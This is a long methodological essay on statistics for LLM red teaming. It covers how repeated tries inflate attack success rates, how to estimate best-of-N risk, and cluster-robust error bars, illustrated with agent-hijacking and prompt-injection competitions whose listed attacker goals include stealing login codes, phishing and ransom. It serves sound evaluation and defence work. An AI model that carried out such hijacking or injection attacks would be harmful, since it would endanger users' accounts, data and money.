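The 0.83 probably overstates how often the model did something harmful, because many of the 160 requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 requests from a different list and a common default setting for randomness. When they sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 7B Chat once, none succeeded. When they sent each one 100 times, half succeeded at least once according to a language-model judge, and about 42% according to an informal manual check. Checking only for refusal phrases gave a figure of 100%.

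More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless responses is 63%.

### The same average with a different spread

The formula with a single p applies to one request, or to a group of equally vulnerable requests. Suppose two invented systems are each tested with 100 requests. System A always answers 20 of them and never answers the other 80. System B has a 20% chance of answering each request on every try.

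| Tries per request | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% |
| 10 | 20% | 89% |
| 50 | 20% | nearly 100% |

A test with one try per request can't distinguish these systems. If an attacker can keep trying, System B eventually answers almost every request, while System A still refuses most of them. But an attacker who wants one of System A's 20 weak requests gets an answer on the first try.

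For n requests with success probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the at-least-once rate is the average of the separate results:

(1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K]

Equal increases in p add less and less to 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a given average one-shot rate, the at-least-once rate is therefore highest when all requests are equally vulnerable. Putting that average into the formula gives the upper limit, which System B reaches. System A stays at the lower limit, which is the average one-shot rate itself.

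Real systems usually fall between these limits. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security company Gray Swan for an Anthropic model from late 2025. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. If every try had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The measured rate was slightly below this prediction at ten tries and far below it at 100, which suggests that some of the attackers' goals were much harder to achieve than others.

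Differences in spread can also reverse a ranking. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attack methods on 159 harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One method had a lower one-shot rate than another but overtook it by the 15th try. After 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other.

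Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the testing procedure reversed the ranking of two attack methods. The first method had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for the second, when it could draw up to 25 responses per request and the second could draw one. When both were limited to five, the first method's rate was 16% and the second's was 66%. The change also reduced the first method's separate lines of search from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

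### Estimating a rate for more tries

A red team that has made n tries at a request, with c successes, could estimate the at-least-once rate for K tries by putting c/n into the formula. This gives too low an answer on average, because of the same diminishing increases. If K is no larger than n, a better estimate is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. The estimate is the share of all possible sets of K tries, out of the n actually made, that contain at least one success. With one success in ten tries, it gives 1 − 126/252, or 50%, for five tries. The simpler method gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

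Predicting results for more tries than the red team made requires a model of how vulnerability varies between requests. Feng and colleagues use a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of requests still unbroken after K tries is approximately a constant times K^(−α), where α is small if many requests are almost invulnerable. If α is 0.4, multiplying the number of tries by ten leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken. If all requests were equally vulnerable, the share would fall much faster. For example, if 60% were unbroken after some number of tries, only 0.6% would be unbroken after ten times as many.

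Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict at-least-once rates for 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The simple method was off by 12.0 points, partly because it assumes that a request with no success in 100 tries will never succeed. The fitted curve applies only to the combination of requests, attack, system and judge that produced it. It also assumes that tries don't influence one another, which is doubtful for human attackers who learn from earlier tries.

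### The ratio depends on the number of tries

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a hijacking competition in which the attack success rate was 0.5% for one model and 8.5% for another. The next table shows how these rates would rise over repeated tries if all tries were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Tries | Safer model | Weaker model | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
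|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% | 17.0 | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% | 12.0 | 54.0 points |
| 100 | 39.4% | 99.99% | 2.5 | 60.6 points |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.7 points |

A report could accurately describe the weaker model as 17 times, 12 times or 2.5 times as vulnerable, depending on how many tries the attacker gets. The risk difference is no more stable, growing at first and then falling almost to zero.

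Under these assumptions, the number of tries an attacker needs is a steadier basis for comparison. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^K = 0.5 gives K = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p). An attacker would need about eight tries for an even chance against the weaker model and about 139 against the safer one. The safer model would require about 18 times as many tries whatever the target probability. If vulnerability were unevenly spread, however, this ratio could also change with the target.

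Readers can calculate such figures only if developers publish results for more than one number of tries. VentureBeat compared safety documents from 2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for several numbers of tries, while OpenAI gave a single score and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark.

### CAISI's tests with 25 tries

In January 2025, before its evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI tested how repetition affects agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments on an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the version released in October 2024. The attacker had five goals:

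- send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient
- download and run a malicious program
- send a two-factor login code to an untrusted recipient
- send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day
- steal and delete the user's five largest cloud files, then send a ransom demand

The average success rate across the five was 57% on a single try and 80% after 25 tries at each attack. About a fifth of the attacks therefore failed every time. If every attack had had an independent 57% chance on each try, the probability of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, so the chance of success must have varied greatly between attacks.

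Some attacks succeeded far more often than the average and others far less, and the rates for individual goals changed considerably with repetition. CAISI singles out the malicious program as an attack that was both often successful and serious, while large-scale data theft succeeded less often but could do great damage. An average over the five goals gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom demand.

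Attackers can also improve by developing new attacks instead of repeating old ones. In another experiment, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks for this model using a random subset of an agent's legitimate tasks, then tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. This gain of 70 percentage points is larger than the 23 points gained from 25 tries, although the two experiments used different collections of tasks. A model's resistance to old attacks, even over many tries, may therefore be a poor predictor of its resistance to new ones.

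These figures describe a two-year-old model, and Anthropic has released many since. Its *System Card* (2026) from September calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external test of indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack used to hijack agents. But repeated tries still helped attackers against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. In a restricted coding environment, the rate stayed at 0% over 200 tries.

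### Several success rates from one competition

A public competition in March and April 2025 produced much more data. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants attacked agents based on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which just over 62,000 succeeded.

| What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of all attempts | 3.4% |
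| Successful interactions, relative to user sessions | 12.7% |
| Target behaviours that someone elicited, for each model | 100% |

The first rate follows from the totals, and the organisers reported the other two. A session could contain several attempts, which helps explain why the second rate is higher than the first. The third rate is 100% because participants kept trying until each model had shown each behaviour. Zou gave another figure in a talk on the results, *Current State of AI Agent Security*: one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%.

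The organisers then built a test from the competition's attacks. They filtered the submissions with a stricter judge and took up to five high-quality attacks for each combination of behaviour and model, which left 4,700 attacks. When they ran these against 19 models, a single query elicited between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. Within ten queries, the share of behaviours elicited approached 100% for most models.

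Ten ordinary attempts would succeed at least once only about 30% of the time, assuming they were independent and each had the competition's average success rate of 3.4%. The test attacks were far stronger because the organisers had picked them from the best of 1.8 million. They succeeded 20% to 60% of the time on the first query, and the same calculation gives 89% to nearly 100% after ten, so most of the increase over ordinary attempts came from selection. The result estimates the risk from an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, which is relevant to defenders because real attackers can also share and reuse what works.

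The models in the competition did not all face the same attackers under the same conditions. OpenAI's o3 entered late, after participants had had weeks to learn what worked on the other models, and the organisers warn that this may have raised the success rate of attacks on it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists several further rounds run by Gray Swan between late 2025 and August 2026, so the earlier rates are best read as a record of the models of spring 2025.

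### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that comparing the two estimands would support the claim if both were known exactly. Measurement validity requires that the reported rates accurately measure those estimands.

The comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 fails the first condition. Attackers care about money and time, and drawing 392 responses might take less of either than running GCG for 500 steps. Success within a fixed budget of money or time would therefore be a sensible estimand, but the researchers would have to state the budget and give both methods the same one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that equal numbers of responses don't guarantee equal computation, and recommend plotting success against budget. They also recommend giving unaltered requests as many tries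 as the attack gets. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a simpler fix for GCG, counting a success if any of 392 versions of the request from its 500 steps works.

Two rates with the same label may not be comparable. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests that at least one technique unlocks, and others use it for the success rate of the single best technique. If two techniques each unlock a different half of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

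Comparisons between categories of harm can fail in a similar way. If the fraud prompts are crude and the weapons prompts are subtle, a higher rate for weapons may reflect the prompts more than the system. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. Comparing the categories would make sense if both sets of prompts represented what users ask.

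Even when the estimands match, the prompts or the judge can violate the second condition. Of the ten "political activities" prompts among the 160 requests above, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one for which compliance would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A judge that makes different mistakes on different systems can also produce different success rates for systems that are equally safe. Kaur calls this critique qualitative because it doesn't include a calculation of how much evidence a given test provides.

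Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply these conditions to all red teaming. A red team may only want an "existence proof", an example showing that a system can fail in a particular way. One genuine success is enough, whether it came on the first try or the 392nd, and the developer can start fixing the problem without knowing how often it occurs. The 100% from the 2025 competition is evidence of this kind. It shows that every model could be made to violate its rules in every way the organisers tested, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed.

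## A prompt-injection competition: error bars when attempts come in groups

In March 2026 Gray Swan published the results of a public competition in indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking. Several AI developers and the US and UK government institutes took part. This competition produced the success rates of 0.5% and 8.5% that illustrated the effect of repeated tries. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

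With this many attempts, the usual error bars are tiny. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. That formula assumes the attempts are independent, but 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and everyone worked on the same short list of scenarios.

### Successes per attempt and per submission

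In each attempt, a participant chose a model and a scenario, wrote the hidden instructions and read the agent's response. A judge assessed the attempt only if the participant submitted it, so the success rate can be calculated by dividing the number of successes by either all attempts or only the submitted ones.

| Denominator | Number | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |
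| Submissions | 67,634 | 8,648 | 12.8% |

The two rates differ by a factor of four. The organisers divided by attempts to get their published rates, so attempts that participants didn't submit count as failures. This could miss some successes, but participants were competing for $40,000 in prizes and had a strong incentive to submit whatever seemed to work. The 12.8% mostly reflects how well participants could tell from the agent's response whether an attack had worked.

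The results also depend on how success is defined. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and also give a final reply that showed no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5% success rate. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest success rate, only 24% of the attempts with a harmful action passed the check on the reply, so its 0.5% success rate implies harmful actions in about 2% of attempts. Counting harmful actions alone would reduce the risk ratio between the two models from 17 to roughly 8.

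### Why the attempts are not independent

A skilled attacker succeeds more often than a beginner, so two attempts by the same person are more alike than two attempts by different people. Attackers also reuse what works. The organisers removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario but kept near-copies. They found one family of 63 successful attacks with almost the same wording, all from one participant, across 21 scenarios and nine models.

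Scenarios create a second kind of grouping, because some are easier to attack than others. About 60 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded (0.5% of 12,000), but they fell in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that count towards the published rates, leaving 24 with none. If each success had been equally likely to fall in any scenario, only about seven would have had none. Some of that unevenness may come from participants making more attempts in some scenarios than in others.

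Participants could choose their targets, which can shift the success rate as well as its error bar. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 10% of the time in one scenario and 1% in another. If participants divide their attempts evenly, the overall success rate is 5.5%. If they make 80% of their attempts in the easier scenario, it is 8.2% for the same model, and no choice of standard error corrects for the difference.

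As precautions, the organisers hid the models' names and gave each participant a randomly chosen default model. Most models also faced between 130 and 160 people, and the organisers argue from this that differences in success rates reflect the models and not uneven attention. Similar headcounts give this some support, but they don't show that the few most active participants divided their time evenly among the models. The organisers also warn that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

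Their text gives 95% intervals for the three kinds of agent, but none for individual models.

| Kind of agent | ASR | Published interval | Independent attempts that would give this width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% | about 90,000 |
| Computer use | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% | about 38,000 |
| Coding | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% | about 85,000 |

The organisers don't state their method, but we can infer it from the widths of the intervals. The last column shows the number of attempts each width implies under the ordinary formula. The three numbers add up to about 213,000, which is most of the attempts in the competition, so the intervals seem to treat every attempt as independent. This is common practice. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures from AI developers and found none that reported how far the results depended on one another.

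### The cluster-robust standard error

The design effect corrects an error bar if one knows the intra-cluster correlation. Miller recommends a method from the social sciences that estimates the correction directly from the results. If s is a single result (0 or 1), s̄ is the overall rate and n is the number of results, then

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters [ Σ within the cluster (s − s̄) ]² )

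The formula subtracts the overall rate from every result, adds up these deviations within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, sums the squares across clusters, takes the square root and divides by n.

The result depends on whether the deviations are added before or after they are squared. If one attacker's ten attempts all succeed in a test with an overall success rate of 50%, each deviation is 0.5. The ordinary formula squares each deviation and then adds them, which gives 2.5. Adding first gives 5, which squares to 25. If five of the ten attempts had failed, adding first would have cancelled the deviations, and the attacker would have contributed nothing.

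The formula allows results within a cluster to be related in any way and clusters to differ in size, but it requires different clusters to be independent. GEE, a regression method for grouped data, uses the same kind of standard error.

Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three tests of ability.

| Test | What forms a cluster | Clustered | Ordinary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | questions about one passage | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 |
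| MGSM | translations of one problem | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | questions about one passage | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 |

DROP and RACE-H are both reading-comprehension tests with several questions per passage. Correcting for this grouping tripled the error bar on DROP but hardly changed it on RACE-H. So the ICC from one test is a poor estimate of another's, even when the tests look alike.

MGSM is the most similar to a red team's set of reworded prompts, because it presents the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Its ratio of 1.88 corresponds to a design effect of 3.5 and an ICC of about 0.28.

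### Ten techniques and three standard errors

In a hypothetical example, a red team tries ten techniques on 100 prompts each, with different prompts for every technique. One technique succeeds 60 times and the other nine succeed twice each. That makes 78 successes in 1,000 attempts, an ASR of 7.8%. The standard error depends on what the 7.8% is meant to estimate.

| Assumption | Standard error | 95% interval |
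|---|---|---|
| These ten techniques are all that matter | 0.65 points | 6.5% to 9.1% |
| All 1,000 attempts are independent | 0.85 points | 6.1% to 9.5% |
| The ten are a sample of many techniques | 5.8 points | −3.6% to 19.2% |

The first row includes only the uncertainty about which prompts succeed under each technique. The variance of each technique's rate is p(1 − p)/100, and the variance of the average is the sum of the ten variances divided by 10². The second row uses √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives a slightly larger result because it also treats each attempt's technique as if it had been drawn at random.

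The third row is the cluster-robust standard error with techniques as clusters. At the overall rate of 7.8%, each technique would have 7.8 successes. The strong technique had 52.2 more than that, and each weak one had 5.8 fewer. The squares of these ten differences add up to 3,027.6, and the square root of that sum, divided by the 1,000 attempts, is 5.5 points. A standard adjustment for having only ten clusters multiplies the variance by 10/9, which raises the standard error to 5.8 points.

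So the error bar is almost seven times as long as it would be if the attempts were treated as independent. The red team has learned a lot about each technique, but it has seen only one that works well, and another ten techniques might include none like it or three.

The competition's attempts show much less variation of this kind. The organisers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 broad strategies, with about four labels per attempt, and nearly all the strategies had success rates between 3% and 4.3%. The overlapping labels blur the differences between strategies, but the attacker and the exact wording probably matter more here than the general type of attack.

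### How wide the competition's intervals could be

Nobody has published the competition's ICC, so we can only roughly estimate its effect. Each model faced about 20,900 attempts on average. If 150 attackers made equal numbers of attempts, each made about 139 per model. An ICC of 0.05 would then give a design effect of 1 + 138 × 0.05, or 7.9, and intervals 2.8 times as wide as those that treat attempts as independent.

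An ICC of 0.05 is near the bottom of the range that Qiu measured in other language-model tests. For a model with an 8.5% attack success rate, attackers' individual rates would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, which seems modest for a group that ranged from beginners to experts.

Unequal contributions make the problem worse. As MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, the ordinary formula leaves out a term for every pair of results in the same cluster. A cluster of m results contains m² − m such pairs (counting each in both orders), so someone who makes ten times as many attempts adds about a hundred times as many pairs. For unequal clusters with the same ICC, the design effect becomes

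1 + ICC × (Σm²/n − 1)

The next table applies it to 20,900 attempts by 150 people. Only the 88% for the top 50 comes from the competition, and that figure covers all models together.

| Who makes the attempts | Design effect | Intervals widen by |
|---|---|---|
| 150 people, equally | 7.9 | 2.8 times |
| 50 people make 88%, 100 make 12% | 17 | 4.2 times |
| 10 people make 50%, 40 make 38%, 100 make 12% | 31 | 5.6 times |

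More attempts by the same people would barely narrow the error bars. If everyone made the same number of attempts, the effective sample size could not exceed the number of attackers divided by the ICC, here 150/0.05, or 3,000. With 50 people making 88% of the attempts, the limit falls to about 1,300. Recruiting another 150 attackers would raise the effective sample size far more than getting more attempts from the current ones.

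The Wilson intervals below apply the table's middle row to individual models. They use the actual number of attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and the average number for the other models.

| Model | ASR | Interval if attempts are independent | Interval with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 8.1% to 8.9% | 7.1% to 10.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.4% | 5.1% to 5.7% | 4.3% to 6.8% |
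| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 4.5% to 5.1% | 3.7% to 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 1.2% to 1.5% | 0.8% to 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.9% to 1.1% | 0.6% to 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 0.4% to 0.6% | 0.2% to 1.1% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table exceeds its margin of error even under the extreme assumption that each attacker's whole campaign is a single trial, which is how Kaur would count adaptive attacks. With 150 equally active attackers and an ICC of 1, the 8-point difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 would have a margin of about 4.6 points either way. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that the models "differed sharply", and clustering gives no reason to doubt it.

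Close rankings are less certain. The organisers observe that the more capable Claude models were also more robust. If attempts were independent, the 0.3-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet would be nearly three times its standard error. With clustering, it is about 0.7 times its standard error, and the 0.5-point gap between Sonnet and Opus is about 1.4 times. Chance differences in who attacked which model could have produced either gap, as well as the gap between DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2.

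Two things could change this. The organisers report that the models' order stayed largely stable throughout the competition, but the same few people made most of the attempts from start to finish, which weakens this evidence. If those people attacked the Claude models about equally, their skill would partly cancel out of the differences, and the gaps would be more certain than these calculations suggest. Checking whether they did requires data showing which participant made each attempt.

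A few comparisons are also between models that faced different sets of scenarios. DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 can't process images, so they faced only 29 scenarios, with no computer use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on computer use, with an attack success rate of 16.2%. Without those scenarios, it would still have the highest rate, but by a smaller margin.

The number of models limits some conclusions, however many attempts are made. The organisers found a correlation of −0.31 between models' scores on a science test and their attack success rates. With only 13 models, several of them from the same families, this is weak evidence (p = 0.3, meaning a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 30% of the time if there were no relationship).

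### Comparing models on the same attacks

When two models face identical prompts, the standard error of the gap between them can come from the prompt-by-prompt differences that Miller recommends. It can also be calculated from the two separate standard errors and the correlation r between the models' results:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

If the two standard errors are equal, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − r. In an example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller says that pairing reduces the variance by a third, but the paper's formula gives a reduction of half.

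Competition attempts don't allow this, because each participant wrote different attacks for different models. After the competition, though, the organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against every model, using only 2,449 for models without image support.

One comparison was between two versions of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time against the version that reasons before it answers and 35% against the version that doesn't. Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of 1.3 points for the difference and an interval from 2.4 to 7.6 points. If the two versions' results had a correlation of 0.5, the paired analysis would give a standard error of 0.9 points and an interval from 3.1 to 6.9 points.

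The attacks still come in families, so pairing doesn't remove the need for clustering. Miller handles this by putting the prompt-by-prompt differences into the cluster-robust formula in place of the individual results. If near-copies and prolific authors produced a design effect of 4, the paired interval for Kimi K2 would double in width, running from 1.3 to 8.7 points, and would still favour the reasoning version.

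The reasoning version did better even though the selection of attacks should have made it look worse, which makes the result more convincing. The collection includes 211 attacks chosen because they had beaten the reasoning version during the competition, and none chosen for beating the other version.

For other models, the way the attacks were selected makes the comparison harder to interpret. The collection contains 344 attacks that had worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5. In the rerun, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini and 2.5% against Claude. Part of that gap exists because the collection had more attacks already known to work against Gemini. Gemini was also no longer the weakest model, since Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier had rates of 53% and 51%.

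### Clustering by attacker and by scenario

The competition's attempts can be grouped by attacker or by scenario, and neither grouping is nested in the other. Clustering only by attacker treats different people's attempts at the same scenario as unrelated, even though they resemble each other, and clustering only by scenario does the same to one person's attempts at different scenarios.

The remedy is two-way clustering. One calculates the clustered variance three times and combines the results:

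variance = variance by attacker + variance by scenario − variance by attacker-and-scenario pair

We subtract the last term so that attempts by the same person at the same scenario aren't counted twice. With invented standard errors of 0.8 points by attacker, 1.2 by scenario and 0.5 by pair, the two-way standard error is √(0.64 + 1.44 − 0.25), or 1.35 points.

Clustering only by pair produces thousands of small clusters and a short error bar, but it wrongly assumes that a person's attempts at two different scenarios are unrelated. MacKinnon and colleagues stress that this is a radically different assumption. They also warn that the subtraction occasionally produces a negative variance. Leaving out the last term avoids this and usually gives a somewhat longer error bar.

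Two-way clustering can show which findings depend on how standard errors are calculated. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political attitudes in language models, had models answer up to 116 survey questions as each of 2,700 people with invented biographies. Its main analysis used ordinary standard errors. With two-way clustering by question and biography, the large effect of a person's ideology remained clear, but several small effects of race and age were no longer statistically significant.

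### When there are few clusters

Cluster-robust standard errors need many clusters, because each cluster supplies only one squared total. With ten techniques, the formula estimates a variance from ten numbers. The estimate also tends to be too low, because the overall rate comes from the same data. A large or unusual cluster pulls that rate towards itself, which makes the cluster's deviation look smaller than it should.

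MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed threshold for how many clusters are enough, including the figure of about 50 that some textbooks suggest. Twenty can be enough in favourable cases, and 200 can be too few in unfavourable ones. The worst problems arise when one cluster is much larger than the rest. In simulations where one cluster held half of all observations, tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate had a rate of almost 50%, even with 201 clusters. A red team has a similar problem when one person writes half of its attacks.

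Clustering also works badly when a comparison has only one cluster on one side. Suppose the invented red team wants a standard error for the 58-point difference between its strong technique and the nine weak ones. Clustering by technique gives a standard error of exactly zero, even though the data include only one strong technique. The strong technique is the only one in its group, so its deviation from the group's rate is zero. The nine weak techniques all have the same rate, so their deviations are zero too.

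The simplest corrections are the factor of 10/9 above and a larger multiplier than 1.96. For ten clusters, the multiplier is usually taken from a t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which gives 2.26. The interval for the 7.8% then runs from −5.3% to 20.9%. MacKinnon and colleagues say this adjustment is often not enough, and the interval still includes negative rates, which are impossible.

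The jackknife leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how far the estimate moves. Leaving out the strong technique lowers the invented rate to 2.0%, while leaving out any one of the weak techniques raises it to 8.4%. For a plain average over clusters of equal size, the jackknife gives the same standard error as the usual formula, 5.8 points. When clusters differ in size, it gives a larger one. The leave-one-out rates are useful even when the two standard errors match, because they show whether a result depends on one technique or one person.

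The cluster bootstrap imitates the drawing of a new sample. It draws ten techniques at random from the ten in the data, allowing repeats, takes all of each technique's results, and recalculates the rate. Many repetitions give a distribution of rates. The invented data are simple enough to work this out exactly:

| Times the strong technique appears | Probability | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 2.0% |
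| 1 | 39% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 19% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 6% | 19.4% |
| 4 or more | 1% | 25.2% or more |

The middle 95% of this distribution runs from 2.0% to 19.4%. Unlike the earlier intervals, this one contains no negative rates. But the distribution consists of a few separate spikes, a warning sign that one or two clusters dominate. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals perform poorly in small tests of language models, and Miller considers them unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

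MacKinnon and colleagues prefer the wild cluster bootstrap for most regressions, and a plain average is the simplest regression. The method keeps every cluster in place and tests one candidate value for the true rate at a time. It calculates how far each cluster lies from the candidate, then randomly flips the signs of these deviations, a whole cluster at a time. If the observed average is extreme compared with the averages from the flipped data, the test rejects the candidate. Ten clusters allow only 1,024 (2¹⁰) patterns of signs, so a computer can try them all. For the invented data, the candidates not rejected at the 5% level range from 2.0% to 21.3%.

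Later simulations in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) showed that combining the jackknife with the wild bootstrap can make results much more reliable when clusters are few or very unequal. But no method can make up for techniques the red team never tried. If techniques come in just two kinds, strong ones that succeed 60% of the time and weak ones that succeed 2% of the time, and one of ten observed techniques is strong, the Wilson interval for the share of strong techniques is 1.8% to 40%. The average success rate over all techniques could then be anywhere from about 3% to 25%, a wider range than either bootstrap interval.

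### Should the error bars allow for clusters at all?

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that the reason to cluster has to come from the design of the study: either the researchers sampled some groups from a larger population of groups, or they assigned treatments to whole groups. They argue that a resemblance between results in the same group is not a sufficient reason. They also reject clustering by everything and accepting the longest error bar because it seems safest.

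They demonstrate this with an artificial population of ten million people in 100 groups. A treatment helps everyone in half of the groups and harms everyone in the other half by the same amount, so its average effect is zero. Each simulated study uses a random 1% of the people, drawn from all 100 groups, and assigns the treatment at random. Over 10,000 simulated studies, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard errors were about seven times as large as the ordinary ones, and their intervals contained the true effect every time.

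The clustered intervals were needlessly wide because they allowed for the possibility that the studies had missed some groups, when the studies had included them all. If the population had contained 1,000 groups and the studies had drawn 100 of them, the clustered standard error would have been right and the ordinary one wrong. The two situations can produce identical data, so no statistical test can distinguish them.

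This is the same choice as between standard errors of 0.65 and 5.8 points for the ten techniques. The standard error can also fall between the two. If only 20 techniques existed and the red team had picked ten of them at random, the standard error would be about 4.1 points, because the team would have missed only half.

MacKinnon and colleagues instead treat the data as one outcome of a random process. They worry more about clustering too little, because this leads to false findings, and they describe choosing the level that gives the largest standard error as a conservative rule. But they agree that clustering too broadly wastes information and leaves fewer clusters to estimate from.

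The two views rarely conflict for repeated responses to one prompt, because a red team almost always wants to generalise beyond its exact prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how training can make models misbehave, treats each prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one cluster. Counting every row separately would have inflated the effective sample size for one of its measurements more than a hundredfold.

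Whether to cluster has to be decided separately for models, scenarios and attackers. The competition compares 13 specific models, so the error bar on one model's rate doesn't need to account for models left out. The organisers designed the scenarios to represent common uses of agents, and clustering by scenario is appropriate if a reader wants to know about other uses. Clustering by attacker is harder to avoid, because a company that deploys one of these agents will face attackers who never entered the competition. Even the wider intervals assume that the 464 volunteers who entered resemble those other attackers.

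## A multimodal red-team study: mixed-effects models and GEE

A cluster-robust standard error widens an error bar to allow for grouped results, but it doesn't measure how much the groups differ. Regression models for grouped data can estimate how much of the variation comes from prompts and how much from raters. They can also compare systems while holding the attack strategy and the kind of harm constant. The two main types are mixed-effects models and generalised estimating equations (GEE). The two can give very different odds ratios for the same data because they estimate different quantities.

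*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) tested four models that accept both images and text: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus and Mistral's Pixtral 12B. Newer models have replaced all four, but the study is a useful worked example because its appendix prints the full regression.

### Design and results

Twenty-six red teamers wrote 726 prompts in 363 pairs. One prompt in each pair included an image, and the other was a text-only equivalent that used the same attack strategy. Every prompt went to all four models, which produced 2,904 responses. Seventeen raters scored the responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had produced them. They gave 47,408 ratings, about 16 per response.

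| Model | ASR, image prompts | ASR, text-only prompts | ASR, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 30% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 14% | 11% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% | 39% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% | 62% |
| All four | 31% | 35% | 33% |

On average, text-only prompts were slightly more effective than prompts with images, although Van Doren and Ford had expected the reverse. Text-only prompts had a large advantage against GPT-4o, but prompts with images did better against Qwen VL Plus.

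The appendix defines the attack success rate as the share of prompts that elicited a harmful response "from any model", but that definition can't apply to a table that gives a separate rate for each model. The paper also doesn't specify which scores count as harmful. *Same Model, Different Weakness*, which had a similar design, counted every score above 1 as harmful.

### Who the "participants" were

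The regression includes a term for each "participant", but the paper uses that word both for the people who wrote prompts and for those who rated responses. Depending on which group is meant, the regression allows for some writers being better attackers than others or for some raters being stricter.

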